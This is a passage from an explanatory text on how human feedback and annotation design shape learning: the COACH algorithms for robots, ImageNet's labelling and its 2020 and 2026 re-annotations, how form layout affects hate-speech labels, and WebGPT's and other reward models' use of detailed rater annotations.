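Q(s, a) is again an estimate of future reward, and V(s) is its average over the actions the learner currently tends to choose in state s. Suppose three actions have Q values of 0, 5 and 10. If the learner nearly always picks the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about +5 and deserves praise. Once the learner nearly always picks the best action, the middle one's advantage falls to about −5 and the best one's to about zero, so the teacher can stop praising the best action.

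COACH uses each piece of feedback, f, to change the policy directly:

change in θ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the learner picks action a in state s, and θ are the parameters that determine this probability. ∇π is the direction in which to change θ to raise π, and α sets the size of the change. Positive feedback makes the last action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero feedback changes nothing, so the learner doesn't forget an action just because the teacher stops commenting on it. The version for robots matches each press to a slightly earlier action, because people react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late. It can also spread a press over a longer stretch of behaviour. MacGlashan's team used this version to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours.

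Leaving the policy unchanged after silence is safe, but it ignores what a reward-focused teacher means by saying nothing after a mistake. The evidence for the advantage reading also has a problem. An alright dog that took its usual route did no better or worse than before, so its advantage was zero, yet its group received the most negative average feedback of the three. Participants may have been annoyed that it hadn't improved. The experiment shows that feedback depends on the learner's history, but it doesn't show that people report the advantage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, a 2019 extension of COACH to the video game Minecraft, nevertheless assumes that they do, on average.

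A teacher may use another kind of feedback anyway. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can end up with a poor policy whether the feedback is the immediate reward for a step, a 1 for a correct action and a 0 for any other, or the advantage. One reason is that COACH leaves out the discount factor and so overvalues distant rewards. Their variant, E-COACH, restores the discount factor, and they prove that it converges for all three kinds of feedback if the teacher is consistent.

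The proof for correct-or-not feedback assumes that a perfect learner collects a 1 at every step forever, but the dog in the garden stops receiving feedback when it reaches the house. E-COACH credits each action with all the discounted feedback that follows. At a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight home therefore collects 3.44, while repeating the six-step loop forever collects 7.04. The reward cycle returns even though the teacher never marked a wrong step as correct.

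### Human and simulated teachers

Researchers often test such algorithms on simulated teachers before trying them on people. Huang, Aronson and Short (2024), in *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs*, reviewed 18 papers on teaching robots and found that 13 used simulated teachers, which usually respond to every action, immediately and without error. They proposed five settings to make a simulated teacher more human: how often it responds, how long it delays, how accurate it is, how strictly it judges imperfect actions, and how much it favours praise or criticism.

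They varied one aspect of the teacher's feedback at a time while a learner that combined Q-learning with TAMER practised driving a taxi on a grid. Rarer, later and less accurate feedback slowed learning. Leniency did more harm, and the learner failed altogether once the teacher accepted bad enough actions. Favouring praise made little difference until the teacher gave no criticism at all. A teacher who never criticises is an extreme version of Loftin's reward-focused teacher, and a learner that ignores silence cannot identify the actions such a teacher disapproves of.

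Huang and colleagues then measured the same five qualities in 22 people who judged a robot arm trying to catch a small robot under a cup. About half the participants left some actions without feedback, all responded with a delay, and about 90% leaned slightly towards praise. Most were also much more lenient than the perfect simulated teacher. This leniency is a concern given the taxi result, but the two tasks are too different to predict how much harm it would do.

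Asking teachers to describe themselves may not solve this. When participants adjusted a simulated teacher to match their own behaviour, their settings for the lean towards praise or criticism correlated with what they had done, but those for delay, strictness and accuracy showed no significant correlation. With 22 participants, the study could have missed a weak correlation, but seven of them set their delay to almost nothing.

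People can also differ in what they are scoring, so the same score from two people could describe quite different mistakes. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 36 people rated a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a game in which players look for three cards that fit together under certain rules. A failed attempt could deserve partial credit for including cards from the correct answer or for coming close to satisfying the rules. Nobody told the participants which to reward. Nine gave significant weight only to the number of correct cards, seven only to how close the cards came to satisfying the rules, and 20 to both.

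To see whether this matters for training, Georgiou and colleagues fitted a simple formula to each person's scores, used it to label ten million simulated boards, and trained a separate neural network on each set of labels. The networks' accuracy on new boards ranged from 3.2% to 100%, with an average of 62.9%. The worst network did little better than guessing, which would be right 1.8% of the time because there are 56 ways to choose three of a board's eight cards. Networks trained on the scoring of people who knew more about machine learning did not do significantly better than the others.

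The formulas applied each person's strategy with perfect consistency, so careless scoring did not cause these gaps. They probably arose because some strategies are harder to learn from the cards alone. Checking how well three cards satisfy the rules requires looking only at those three, but counting how many belong to the correct answer requires finding that answer first. Participants had the answer highlighted on their screens when they gave their scores, but the networks were not given it.

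## Crowdsourced labels for images and hate speech: the question asked and the label learned

Crowdworkers who label photographs or tweets usually answer a fixed question with yes or no, so they have less freedom than people who score a robot's moves and decide for themselves what each score means. The datasets built from the crowdworkers' answers often leave out both the question and the options shown.

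### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers have used since 2010 to train and test image classifiers. Its most popular version, ImageNet-1k, has 1,000 categories, about 1.2 million training images, and 50,000 validation images for measuring accuracy. According to *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* (2026), it is still the standard dataset for this work. Most researchers still use the original labels from 2012, as Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*.

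Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how ImageNet's images were labeled in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The team took categories from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and searched for each category's name on image search engines. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw a batch of the results with a definition of the category and a Wikipedia link. They marked every image that contained the object, and the instructions encouraged them to do so even if the scene was cluttered or contained many objects. An image entered the dataset if a convincing majority of workers accepted it.

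The label therefore came from the search query, and workers could only confirm or reject it. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues stress in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) that workers never chose between categories and didn't know what the other categories were.

This design made sense because nobody can keep 1,000 categories in mind while looking at a photograph. It also seemed to work, since the ImageNet team found only five errors when it checked 1,500 test images by hand.

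The organisers of the ImageNet competition partly allowed for objects that the label didn't name. Programs could submit a list of categories for each image, and only the best match counted, so naming a second object didn't lower the score. Later researchers mostly reported top-1 accuracy, which counts only a program's first answer. That measure treats the label as the only correct answer, even though the label meant only that the object was somewhere in the picture.

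### One photograph in the softmax loss

The label used in training can depend on which search found the image. Suppose a photograph shows a terrier next to a soccer ball. A search for "soccer ball" found it, workers confirmed that it contained one, and it was labeled "soccer ball". If a search for "Scotch terrier" had found it instead, workers would have confirmed that too, and the label would be "Scotch terrier".

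A classifier gives each category k a score, s(k), and the softmax function turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities:

P(k) = e^s(k) / (e^s(1) + e^s(2) + ... + e^s(1000))

The probabilities add up to 1, so one category's probability can rise only if others fall. The loss for this photograph is −log P(soccer ball).

Suppose the classifier recognises both objects and assigns a probability of 0.48 to the ball, 0.48 to the terrier and 0.04 to the other 998 categories combined, for a loss of 0.73. As with the reward model, the slope for each score is the probability minus the label, P(k) − z(k), where z(k) is 1 for the labelled category, here the ball, and 0 for every other. The slopes are −0.52 for the ball, +0.48 for the terrier and +0.04 for the other 998 categories combined. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its slope, so it raises the ball's score and pushes the terrier's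 down twelve times as hard as the scores of all the absent categories combined. If the classifier had missed the terrier, training would barely lower the terrier's score, so the penalty is largest when the classifier correctly recognises the second object.

This is reinterpreted input, because the workers meant that the photograph contained a ball, but training treats their answer as meaning that it contains a ball and nothing else on the list.

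Suppose the training set has many such photographs, half labelled "soccer ball" and half "Scotch terrier". If the classifier can't predict which label a photograph will have, it does best by giving each object a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. It can lower that loss only by finding clues to which search produced the photograph. For example, people who upload pictures of their terriers may tend to put the dog in the centre. Using such a clue lowers the loss without improving the classifier's ability to recognise dogs or balls.

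### Two re-annotation studies from 2020

Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 validation images, ten from each category. For each image, they combined the original label with the guesses of ten classifiers, which gave about 14 possible labels. Annotators first judged each label in isolation, as in the original task. A new group then saw the few most popular labels for an image side by side, chose one label for each distinct object, and identified the main object.

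More than a fifth of the images (2,156) contained objects from at least two categories. For 650 of these, most annotators chose a main object other than the one in the ImageNet label. In one group of photographs, the label was "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, but annotators thought the main object was the military uniform.

When asked about each label in isolation, annotators also accepted many doubtful ones. For nearly 40% of the images, they accepted some other label at least as often as the original. They often accepted several labels, sometimes as many as ten, even when they saw only one object. They selected far fewer when they could compare the options. This suggests that much of the confusion came from the form, although most people would struggle to tell two terrier breeds apart with any form.

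Top-1 accuracy was about ten percentage points lower on images with several objects. The gap almost disappeared when Tsipras and colleagues counted the label of any object in the image as correct. Many of the classifiers' apparent mistakes on these images were correct labels for an object other than the one the dataset had labeled.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, covered the whole validation set. They kept the original label wherever their six classifiers all agreed with it, which left 24,889 images to re-annotate. Five raters saw each image with up to eight possible labels and answered yes, no or maybe for each label, with instructions to answer yes or no only if they were 95% sure. The team then combined the answers using a statistical method that estimates each rater's error rate. The final set has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and excludes the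 other 3,163 images because no label survived.

The re-annotation covered only the half of the dataset where classifiers had disagreed with the label. About 29% of those images had several valid labels, either because they showed several objects or because ImageNet has near-duplicate categories such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". These images make up roughly 15% of the full set of 50,000.

Beyer and colleagues then counted a classifier's top prediction as correct if it was among the new labels. The original ImageNet labels scored 90.02% by this measure, and the two best single classifiers scored 90.55% and 90.54%. Classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels therefore predicted what raters would accept slightly better than the labels themselves did.

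The classifiers had also learned which label the dataset tended to use when several were correct. Of the photographs labelled "desktop computer", 87% also showed a monitor and 78% a keyboard, both of which are ImageNet categories. A program that recognised every object perfectly and named one at random would match the original label only 29.9% of the time, whereas two of the leading classifiers matched it 71.1% of the time.

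Tsipras and colleagues found that classifiers predicted the ImageNet label much better than chance even on images where annotators considered something else the main object. In those cases at least, the classifiers were probably using clues to how the dataset was made. In other cases, a classifier may have a sensible reason to name the computer before the keyboard, since a photograph found by searching for "desktop computer" may make the whole computer more prominent.

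Beyer and colleagues also tried to improve training by replacing the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each category, so that the terrier's probability no longer had to fall when the ball's rose. This raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on the new labels from 82.5% to 83.0%. The gain was small, perhaps because the training data still marks the terrier as absent (its z is 0).

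They got a larger gain by also removing the roughly 10% of training images whose labels disagreed with a strong classifier's predictions. With ten times the usual amount of training, ResNet-50 reached 84.1% with both changes and 81.6% with neither. Without the changes, ResNet-50 did worse after the longer training than after the usual amount, as one would expect if extra training taught it more of the labels' faults.

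### What the 2026 relabelling changed

The accuracy figures from 2020 are out of date because newer classifiers have overtaken the ones in those studies. The labels have changed much less. Volkov's team trained seven annotators to relabel all 50,000 validation images, but nobody has relabelled the 1.2 million training images by hand.

The team found that 33.3% of the images had several valid labels and about 12% had a wrong original label, including 3.8% that had no valid label. The original team's check had suggested an error rate of 0.3%. The difference is partly due to the question raters were asked. In one of Beyer's examples, a picture of a feather boa looks acceptable as a "quill" until one learns that "feather boa" is also a category. Expertise also matters, as when Volkov's team had to trace one photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah to establish that a "Saharan horned viper"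 was really a sidewinder.

The new labels affected some programs much more than others:

| Model | Type | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, new labels | Accuracy where the original label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 71.0% | 77.0% | 45.7% |
| EffNet-L2 | Supervised classifier | 89.8% | 90.5% | 36.3% |
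| EVA-02 | Supervised classifier | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |

The last column covers images with one valid label. The supervised classifiers, which learned from ImageNet's labels, are far ahead overall but fall behind on images where those labels were wrong. This fits the idea that they learned the dataset's mistakes along with its categories. Language models that learned from broader data had less opportunity to learn those mistakes, and the old labels understated their accuracy by five or six points.

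One reason to treat those gains with caution is that Volkov's annotators could see suggestions from other models. In a second round of checking, these came from multimodal language models. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that the suggestions may have nudged annotators towards certain labels, which could favour models of the same type.

The share of images with several labels also depends on how the relabelling team words its task. Estimates from earlier projects ranged from 11.0% to 21.6%. Volkov's team got a higher figure partly because it first told annotators to label every visible object. Annotators zoomed in and found socks and car wheels a few dozen pixels wide, so the labels depended on how closely each annotator looked. The team then limited the task to objects that people notice at once.

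*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) reports a similar problem with ImageNetV2, a later test set built by imitating the original procedure. It estimates that about 48% of ImageNetV2 images have several labels, compared with 16% in the original. An earlier project that looked at 1,000 images found 34.4% for ImageNetV2 and 30.0% for the original. The two projects differed in sampling and procedure, so it is hard to say how much more often the newer images have several labels.

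### Five layouts for the same tweets

Whether a photograph contains a soccer ball is a factual question, even if the label omits a dog that is also in the picture. Whether a tweet is hate speech depends much more on judgment, so the design of the labeling form might affect the answer itself. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Annotation Sensitivity* by having people label the same 3,000 tweets through five screen layouts.

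The researchers recruited 917 US annotators through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and randomly assigned each to one layout. Everyone read the same definitions, which described hate speech as language that expressed hatred towards a targeted group or was meant to humiliate or insult its members. Offensive language was defined as language that was highly offensive to some people but fell short of hate speech. The tutorial also showed that one tweet could contain both. Each annotator labelled up to 50 tweets, and every tweet received three judgments in each layout.

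| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

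The share of judgments that labeled a tweet as hate speech was a quarter higher in the fourth layout than in the first, a difference of roughly 600 labels with about 9,000 judgments in each layout. The layout probably caused the difference, because the tweets and definitions were the same and raters were randomly assigned to layouts.

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common layout in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. They suggest that annotators may have ticked one box that seemed good enough and moved on, and that seeing the two categories together may have made people dwell on the difference and choose one. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the team regrets not testing a single screen with the options in reverse order.

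Fatigue may explain some of the other differences. In the last two layouts, annotators went through all their tweets twice, and they applied each kind of label less often when it came in the second round.

In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues summarise, a single screen produced more offensive language labels (40.0%) than two screens did (35.4% or 33.8%, depending on the order). In the 2023 study, a single screen produced fewer. Layout affected the labels in both studies, but in opposite directions, which makes it harder to give designers general advice.

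### How the trained classifiers performed

Kern and colleagues then trained separate classifiers on the labels from each layout. They used BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, so the scores don't reflect what current models can do. They trained each classifier on 2,250 tweets and tested it on the other 750 against the labels from every layout. They repeated the training ten times and averaged the results.

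The team measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hateful tweets a classifier identifies and the share of other tweets it correctly leaves unflagged. Guessing gives 0.5. On test labels pooled from all five layouts, the hate speech classifiers scored between 0.681 and 0.704, depending on which layout produced their training labels. The offensive language classifiers scored between 0.772 and 0.802, and the lowest-scoring one was trained on labels from the single screen.

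The layout used to collect the test labels also affected the scores. Offensive language classifiers scored below average on single-screen labels, whichever layout they had learned from, but hate speech classifiers scored highest on them. A team that changed only the layout for its test labels could therefore believe that its classifier had improved or got worse.

Kern and colleagues report that classifiers did not do best on test labels from their own layout, as they should have if they had learned a clearly different idea of hate speech from each one. This is the main weakness in the case that layout changes what a classifier learns. The differences between training layouts were also only two or three points.

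Balanced accuracy may not be sensitive enough to settle the question. Suppose one classifier flags 60% of hateful tweets and 20% of the others, while a second flags 70% and 30%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 0.70. But if a fifth of tweets are hateful, the first flags 28% of all tweets and the second flags 38%, a difference that matters to anyone whose posts the classifier might remove.

### What "hate speech" can mean in a data file

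A file of labelled tweets typically has one column called "hate speech", filled with ones and zeros. In Kern's two-screen layouts, a zero means that the annotator answered no to a direct question. On the single screen, it could also mean that the annotator thought "offensive language" fit better, or ticked one box and stopped reading, and the column doesn't distinguish these cases.

The meanings differ even more between projects:

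| Form | What the value records |
|---|---|
| Tick hate speech, offensive language, both or neither | Whether each description applies |
| Choose one of hate, offensive or neutral | Which description fits best |
| Answer "In your opinion, does this statement constitute hate speech?" | The annotator's own view |
| Check for features such as an insult and a named group | Whether the text meets the project's definition |
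| Answer ten graded questions, combined into a score | A position on a scale of severity |

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) used the second form. *Discipline and Label* (2024) contrasts the third form, which invites personal judgment, with the fourth, which is meant to suppress it. The last form comes from the University of California, Berkeley. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) describes the university's corpus, which uses a scale that runs from speech that counters hatred to speech that calls for genocide and corrects for how severely each annotator tends to rate.

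Under Kern's instructions, annotators should tick both boxes for a tweet that insults someone with an ethnic slur. With a three-way choice they must pick one label, so a careful annotator picks "hate", and the tweet doesn't count as offensive. If someone merged the two datasets, the "offensive" column would contain a one and a zero for the same text, even though both annotators had followed their instructions. With more annotators on each project, the two datasets would contradict each other more consistently.

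### Labels as survey answers

Kern's team designed its experiment around findings from survey research, which has studied such effects for decades. For example, people respond differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Survey researchers also know that people answer questions on which they have no settled opinion, and Ghafouri and colleagues apply this finding to the training of chat models.

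By 2026, several groups were treating annotation as a form of measurement. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They describe four stages: defining the concept, building a form to measure it, applying the form, and checking whether the results are reliable (similar when the measurement is repeated) and valid (capturing the intended concept).

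Harvey and colleagues argue that annotation teams too often treat agreement between annotators as proof of quality. Annotators can agree because they have all misread an instruction the same way. The problem with ImageNet was different, because its workers could correctly agree that a photograph contained a ball without showing that "soccer ball" was the best category for the picture.

The interviews covered a small sample of North American researchers, none hired as full-time crowdworkers for the study, so they provide little evidence of how people who label data for a living understand these forms. But the distinction between agreement and validity doesn't depend on the interviews.

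Small additions to a form can change both the average answer and how much raters agree. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared 60 annotators who first completed a step meant to draw on their lived experience with 44 who did not. The first group gave higher average harm ratings (3.12 against 2.78) and disagreed more about the same item. A team that judged quality by agreement alone would prefer the form without the extra step, but lower agreement doesn't show which ratings were closer to the truth.

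Replacing people with language models doesn't avoid the problem. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models label Kern's 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs, with three runs of each. The designs used the same definitions but varied whether the model judged both categories together, whether it received one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence.

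Repeated runs of the same model and design agreed closely, with a median kappa of 0.91 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). When only the design changed, the median fell to 0.76. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Much of that range came from the choice of model, but design also affected the labels. Showing six tweets at once, for instance, lowered the share labelled as offensive language by 5.9 percentage points on average.

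People and models sometimes reacted differently. Asking about both categories together lowered the share of offensive language by about 6 points for people and raised it by 2.7 points for the models. A team can't assume that a form tested on one will work the same way on the other.

### Whether more data averages the effect out

A few points of difference between forms would hardly matter to a large model trained on millions of labels if they came from random errors, because those cancel out. If tired annotators sometimes click the wrong button, some hateful tweets get a zero and some harmless ones get a one. A classifier with enough examples can still learn which tweets most people consider hateful, as long as the mistakes are about equally likely in both directions and don't depend on the tweet.

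Suppose 60% of annotators label a large set of very similar borderline tweets as hate speech when asked directly, but only 45% do so when "offensive language" is an option on the same screen. A classifier's average cross-entropy loss on these tweets is lowest when its predicted probability of hate speech equals m, the share of labels that mark them as hate speech, so adding the option lowers the best prediction from 0.60 to 0.45.

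A classifier trained on answers to the direct question therefore moves towards a score of 0.60 for these tweets, and one trained on the single screen moves towards 0.45. If a platform removes tweets that score above 0.5, only the first classifier removes them. With 100 independent labels, m typically misses its long-run value by about five points, so chance could hide the difference. With 10,000 labels, the typical error falls to half a point, which brings each classifier closer to the value its form produces.

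At the hate speech rate of about 30% in Kern's experiment, 3,000 independent labels have a typical random error of 0.8 points. A hundred times as many labels would cut that error to 0.08 points, but the expected gap of 6.7 points between the first and fourth layouts would stay the same. Reiter and colleagues calculate that, for the human labels, variation between layouts makes the total variance 13 to 15 times as large as sampling error alone. A margin of error that ignores layout would need to be nearly four times as wide to account for it. They note that collecting more items with one design reduces sampling error but provides no information about untried designs.

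Some of the disagreement in Kern's study averaged out. On hate speech, the majority labels from different layouts agreed only moderately (0.48 to 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement), while the classifiers trained on them agreed more closely (0.75 to 0.84). With only three judgments per tweet in each layout, the majority labels contained a lot of random noise, and training smoothed out part of it. The study does not show how much of the remaining disagreement came from layout, because two classifiers trained on the same labels would also differ somewhat.

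In ImageNet, a much larger dataset, better classifiers learned more of the labelling habits. Among the weaker half of the classifiers Beyer and colleagues compared, each extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 points on the new labels. Among the stronger half, it came with only 0.51 points. Part of the later improvement was in predicting ImageNet's labels rather than in recognising objects.

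A model trained on many sources may be less tied to any one form, which would explain why the multimodal language models gained most from Volkov's relabelling. That partly supports the objection, but the benefit comes from the variety of the data rather than its amount. Nobody in these studies trained a current large model on hate speech labels collected with different layouts. Reiter and colleagues trained no classifiers and name this as the next experiment.

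Designers can sometimes turn a systematic shift into random noise. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next one seemed less subjective. If everyone had read the texts in the same order, they would all have scored the same texts too low. The project gave each annotator a different random order, so the effect fell on different texts for each person and could cancel out with enough annotators.

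Kern and colleagues similarly recommend using several layouts in the same project. The resulting labels depend less on any one layout, and if the file records which layout produced each label, the team can measure the differences. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) recommends collecting repeated judgments and having annotators overlap on the same items to separate the sources of variation. However, mixing layouts won't show which one is right. The five hate speech rates in Kern's study average 30.0%, and adding a sixth layout with a different rate would change that figure.

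The form's effect on the labels matters less for some uses. If a researcher only wants to know whether hate speech rose between two years, and the form adds the same number of points in both, the shift cancels out. Reiter and colleagues warn that researchers have to check this, because a form may affect some groups or periods more than others. The cancellation doesn't help a content filter, which has to decide about each tweet separately.

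## WebGPT: a seven-step annotation reduced to one rating

Workers labelling photographs and tweets could record little more than yes or no. In 2021, OpenAI gave its raters a form that recorded far more, but trained on only one field. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) adapted the language model GPT-3 to search the web, collect quotes and write a paragraph-length answer with references. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. To teach the model which answers were better, OpenAI paid contractors to compare them in pairs.

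### The form

| Step | What the contractor did | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the question and flagged it if it made no sense or should not be answered | A flag ended the comparison |
| 2 | Read the first answer and its references | Nothing to record |
| 3 | Rated how trustworthy the answer's sources were | None |
| 4 | Marked each claim for how well supported it was and how relevant | None |
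| 5 | Repeated steps 2 to 4 for the second answer | None |
| 6 | Compared the answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence | None |
| 7 | Gave an overall rating | Supplied the whole label |

The comparisons in steps 6 and 7 offered five options, from "A much better" through "Equally good" to "B much better". Contractors could use their judgment for the overall rating, but the instructions ranked the criteria, with unsupported information first and whether the answer dealt with the core question second.

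A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Contractors did not have to judge whether it was true, a task Nakano and colleagues thought would be too difficult and subjective.

On this form, the rater of the rice question could have marked the sentence about storage time as unsupported, but that mark, like the comment in the box, would not have reached the learner.

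### What training used

Nakano and colleagues openly state that they "only used the final comparison rating in training". They also merged "much better" with "better", which left three labels: A better, B better or a tie.

WebGPT treated a tie as a 50% label in the loss, so z was 0.5. If the reward model gives A a 73% chance of winning (P = 0.73), the slope P − z is +0.23 for a tie, which pulls the two scores together. For a vote for A, z is 1 and the slope is −0.27, which pushes the scores further apart.

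OpenAI collected 21,548 comparisons at an average of about ten minutes each, or roughly 3,600 hours of work. A choice among three labels carries at most 1.58 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 3), which it reaches only if all three are equally common. All the labels together would fit into about 4.3 kilobytes. The final reward models trained on about 16,000 of the comparisons, and the team kept the other 5,500 for evaluation.

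The process was less wasteful than these numbers make it look. Contractors must have spent much of the ten minutes reading two long answers and their references, which any careful overall rating requires. For most of the project, they also had to complete every step only 10% of the time, and the rest of the time only the final rating was compulsory. Nakano and colleagues don't report how often contractors filled in the optional fields.

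Towards the end, OpenAI removed the question flags, which it thought contractors were overusing, and made the ratings for unsupported information and coherence compulsory. Training used neither rating, so the team presumably wanted them for their effect on contractors.

### Whether the extra steps improved the rating

Nakano and colleagues said they designed the procedure to have that effect, reducing noise in the labels by making each comparison as unambiguous as possible. Marking claims could help in the same way as writing the comment on the rice question.

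This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, counting a tie against a non-tie as half an agreement. There is no comparable figure for contractors who gave only an overall rating. If OpenAI chose the compulsory 10% at random, it could have checked whether people agreed more often on those comparisons than on the others.

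The overall ratings were good enough to train a useful system. WebGPT's best model wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one its reward model scored highest. Raters preferred the returned answers to those of OpenAI's human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

There is one hint that reducing the annotation to a single rating did harm. Contractors rated the trustworthiness of sources, but those ratings could affect the reward model only by influencing the overall verdict. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, WebGPT sometimes quoted highly unreliable sources, and in one case it asserted that a wish can come true "by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues suspect that these questions were too unlike the Reddit questions. Training on the source ratings might have helped, but they don't report testing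 this.

### The failed attempt to use the other fields

The team did try to use some of the discarded annotations in an auxiliary loss. This means giving the reward model a second task during training, such as predicting whether a claim is supported, and adding its errors to the total:

total loss = preference loss + λ · annotation loss

The weight λ sets how much the second task counts. Only the preference score matters after training. The hope is that learning to recognise unsupported claims will also help the model predict preferences. Nakano and colleagues report, in one sentence and without figures, that they could not significantly improve the reward model's validation accuracy, which is how often it predicts the overall rating on unseen comparisons.

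This counts against the simplest criticism, that OpenAI discarded information that would have made its reward model clearly more accurate. It also makes sense if the procedure worked as intended, because an overall rating based on the earlier steps already reflected much of the information from those steps.

However, the test could have missed a worthwhile gain. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. At that rate, an auxiliary loss as valuable as 8,000 more comparisons, or about 1,300 hours of work, would have added about one point. For a model that is right 70% of the time, accuracy measured on 5,500 comparisons has a typical random error of 0.6 points, so a one-point gain could be hard to tell from chance. Raters also probably left many of the optional fields blank, which would have left less data for the auxiliary loss.

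Validation accuracy is also a narrow measure. Picking the best of 64 answers favors those the reward model overrates. A reward model that scores confident but unsupported claims slightly too high may do well on ordinary pairs and still select the worst of these claims from a large batch. The experiment tried only one use of the annotations, and Nakano and colleagues called the idea a promising direction for further research.

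Outsiders can't repeat the experiment with the data OpenAI released, because it leaves out the marks on claims and the ratings of sources. The file holds 19,578 comparisons, each with the question, the quotes, the answers and a score from −1 to 1 for the strength of the preference, which can be used to separate "much better" from "better".

### What the contractors knew

OpenAI surveyed contractors who had completed at least 32 tasks, once about writing demonstrations and twice about comparisons. The contractors rated their agreement with five statements: the instructions were clear, the task was enjoyable, the task was repetitive, the pay was fair, and they were glad to have done it. OpenAI also asked about better tools, ways to make the task more engaging, and any shortcuts they had found. The great majority enjoyed the work and thought the pay fair, though a significant minority found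 it repetitive.

None of the questions covered what contractors thought would happen to their annotations, and the paper gives no evidence that they knew which fields were used in training. They may have learned this from the video and detailed instruction document they received. They could also have inferred it from the form, since the overall rating was the only part they could never skip. OpenAI paid by the hour, so unused annotations did not cost contractors money. As with the rice comment, the risk was that contractors might rely on their marks and take less care over the final rating.

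### Second tasks that helped

DeepMind built a similar system, GopherCite, and did use its raters' more detailed judgments. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes a form on which raters marked whether each answer was plausible and whether its quote supported it, then chose the answer they preferred. DeepMind fine-tuned its model only on answers that passed both checks. It also trained the reward model to predict both the marks and the preferences, weighting them equally. The finished system gave plausible and supported answers to 80% of questions in one test set and 67% in another, but these figures don't isolate the effect of using the marks.

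*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a closer test of what WebGPT tried. It gave a reward model two output layers, one that learned from pairwise preferences and one that predicted separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. With a small model and human-annotated scores, joint training raised the average from 64.2 to 71.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers. More than half of the gain came from the safety questions.

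Some of that improvement may be due to extra data, because the jointly trained model was also trained on thousands of answers that the preference-only model was not. Another of their experiments avoids this problem by using quality scores only for answers already in the preference data. A chat model then generated up to 405 answers to each question, each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and a larger reward model scored the selected answers. The joint model's selections scored higher than those of every baseline. In a further test, the larger model's scores fell as a preference-only model chose from more answers, but kept rising for the joint model.

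This kind of benefit might not have shown up in WebGPT's validation accuracy. But these experiments used another model as the judge, so they are weaker evidence about what people would prefer.

Companies also use such grades in production. According to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple trains its reward model on preferences and on grades for individual answers, which serve as regularisation (a restraint on fitting the preference labels too closely). Apple's graders disagreed on 20–30% of the preference data. The company therefore trained a second reward model to identify prompts on which preferences and helpfulness grades were consistent, and used it to choose prompts for training. These prompts raised results on Arena Hard, a chat benchmark, by 4%, and overall satisfaction in human tests by 1.3–2.0%. Those gains come from choosing better prompts, so they don't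 measure what the grades add to the reward model.

### Training on marked passages

An overall rating doesn't identify which sentence was at fault. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had workers mark irrelevant passages, factual errors and missing information in answers to questions. They trained a separate reward model for each kind of error and rewarded the language model as it wrote.

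In one of their examples, an answer states falsely that water takes longer to boil at high altitude, then adds correctly that it boils at a lower temperature there. A model trained on preferences gives the whole answer −0.35. The separate models score each sentence for relevance and accuracy, so only the false one is penalized. The false sentence gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for accuracy, and the true one gets +0.3 and +0.5.

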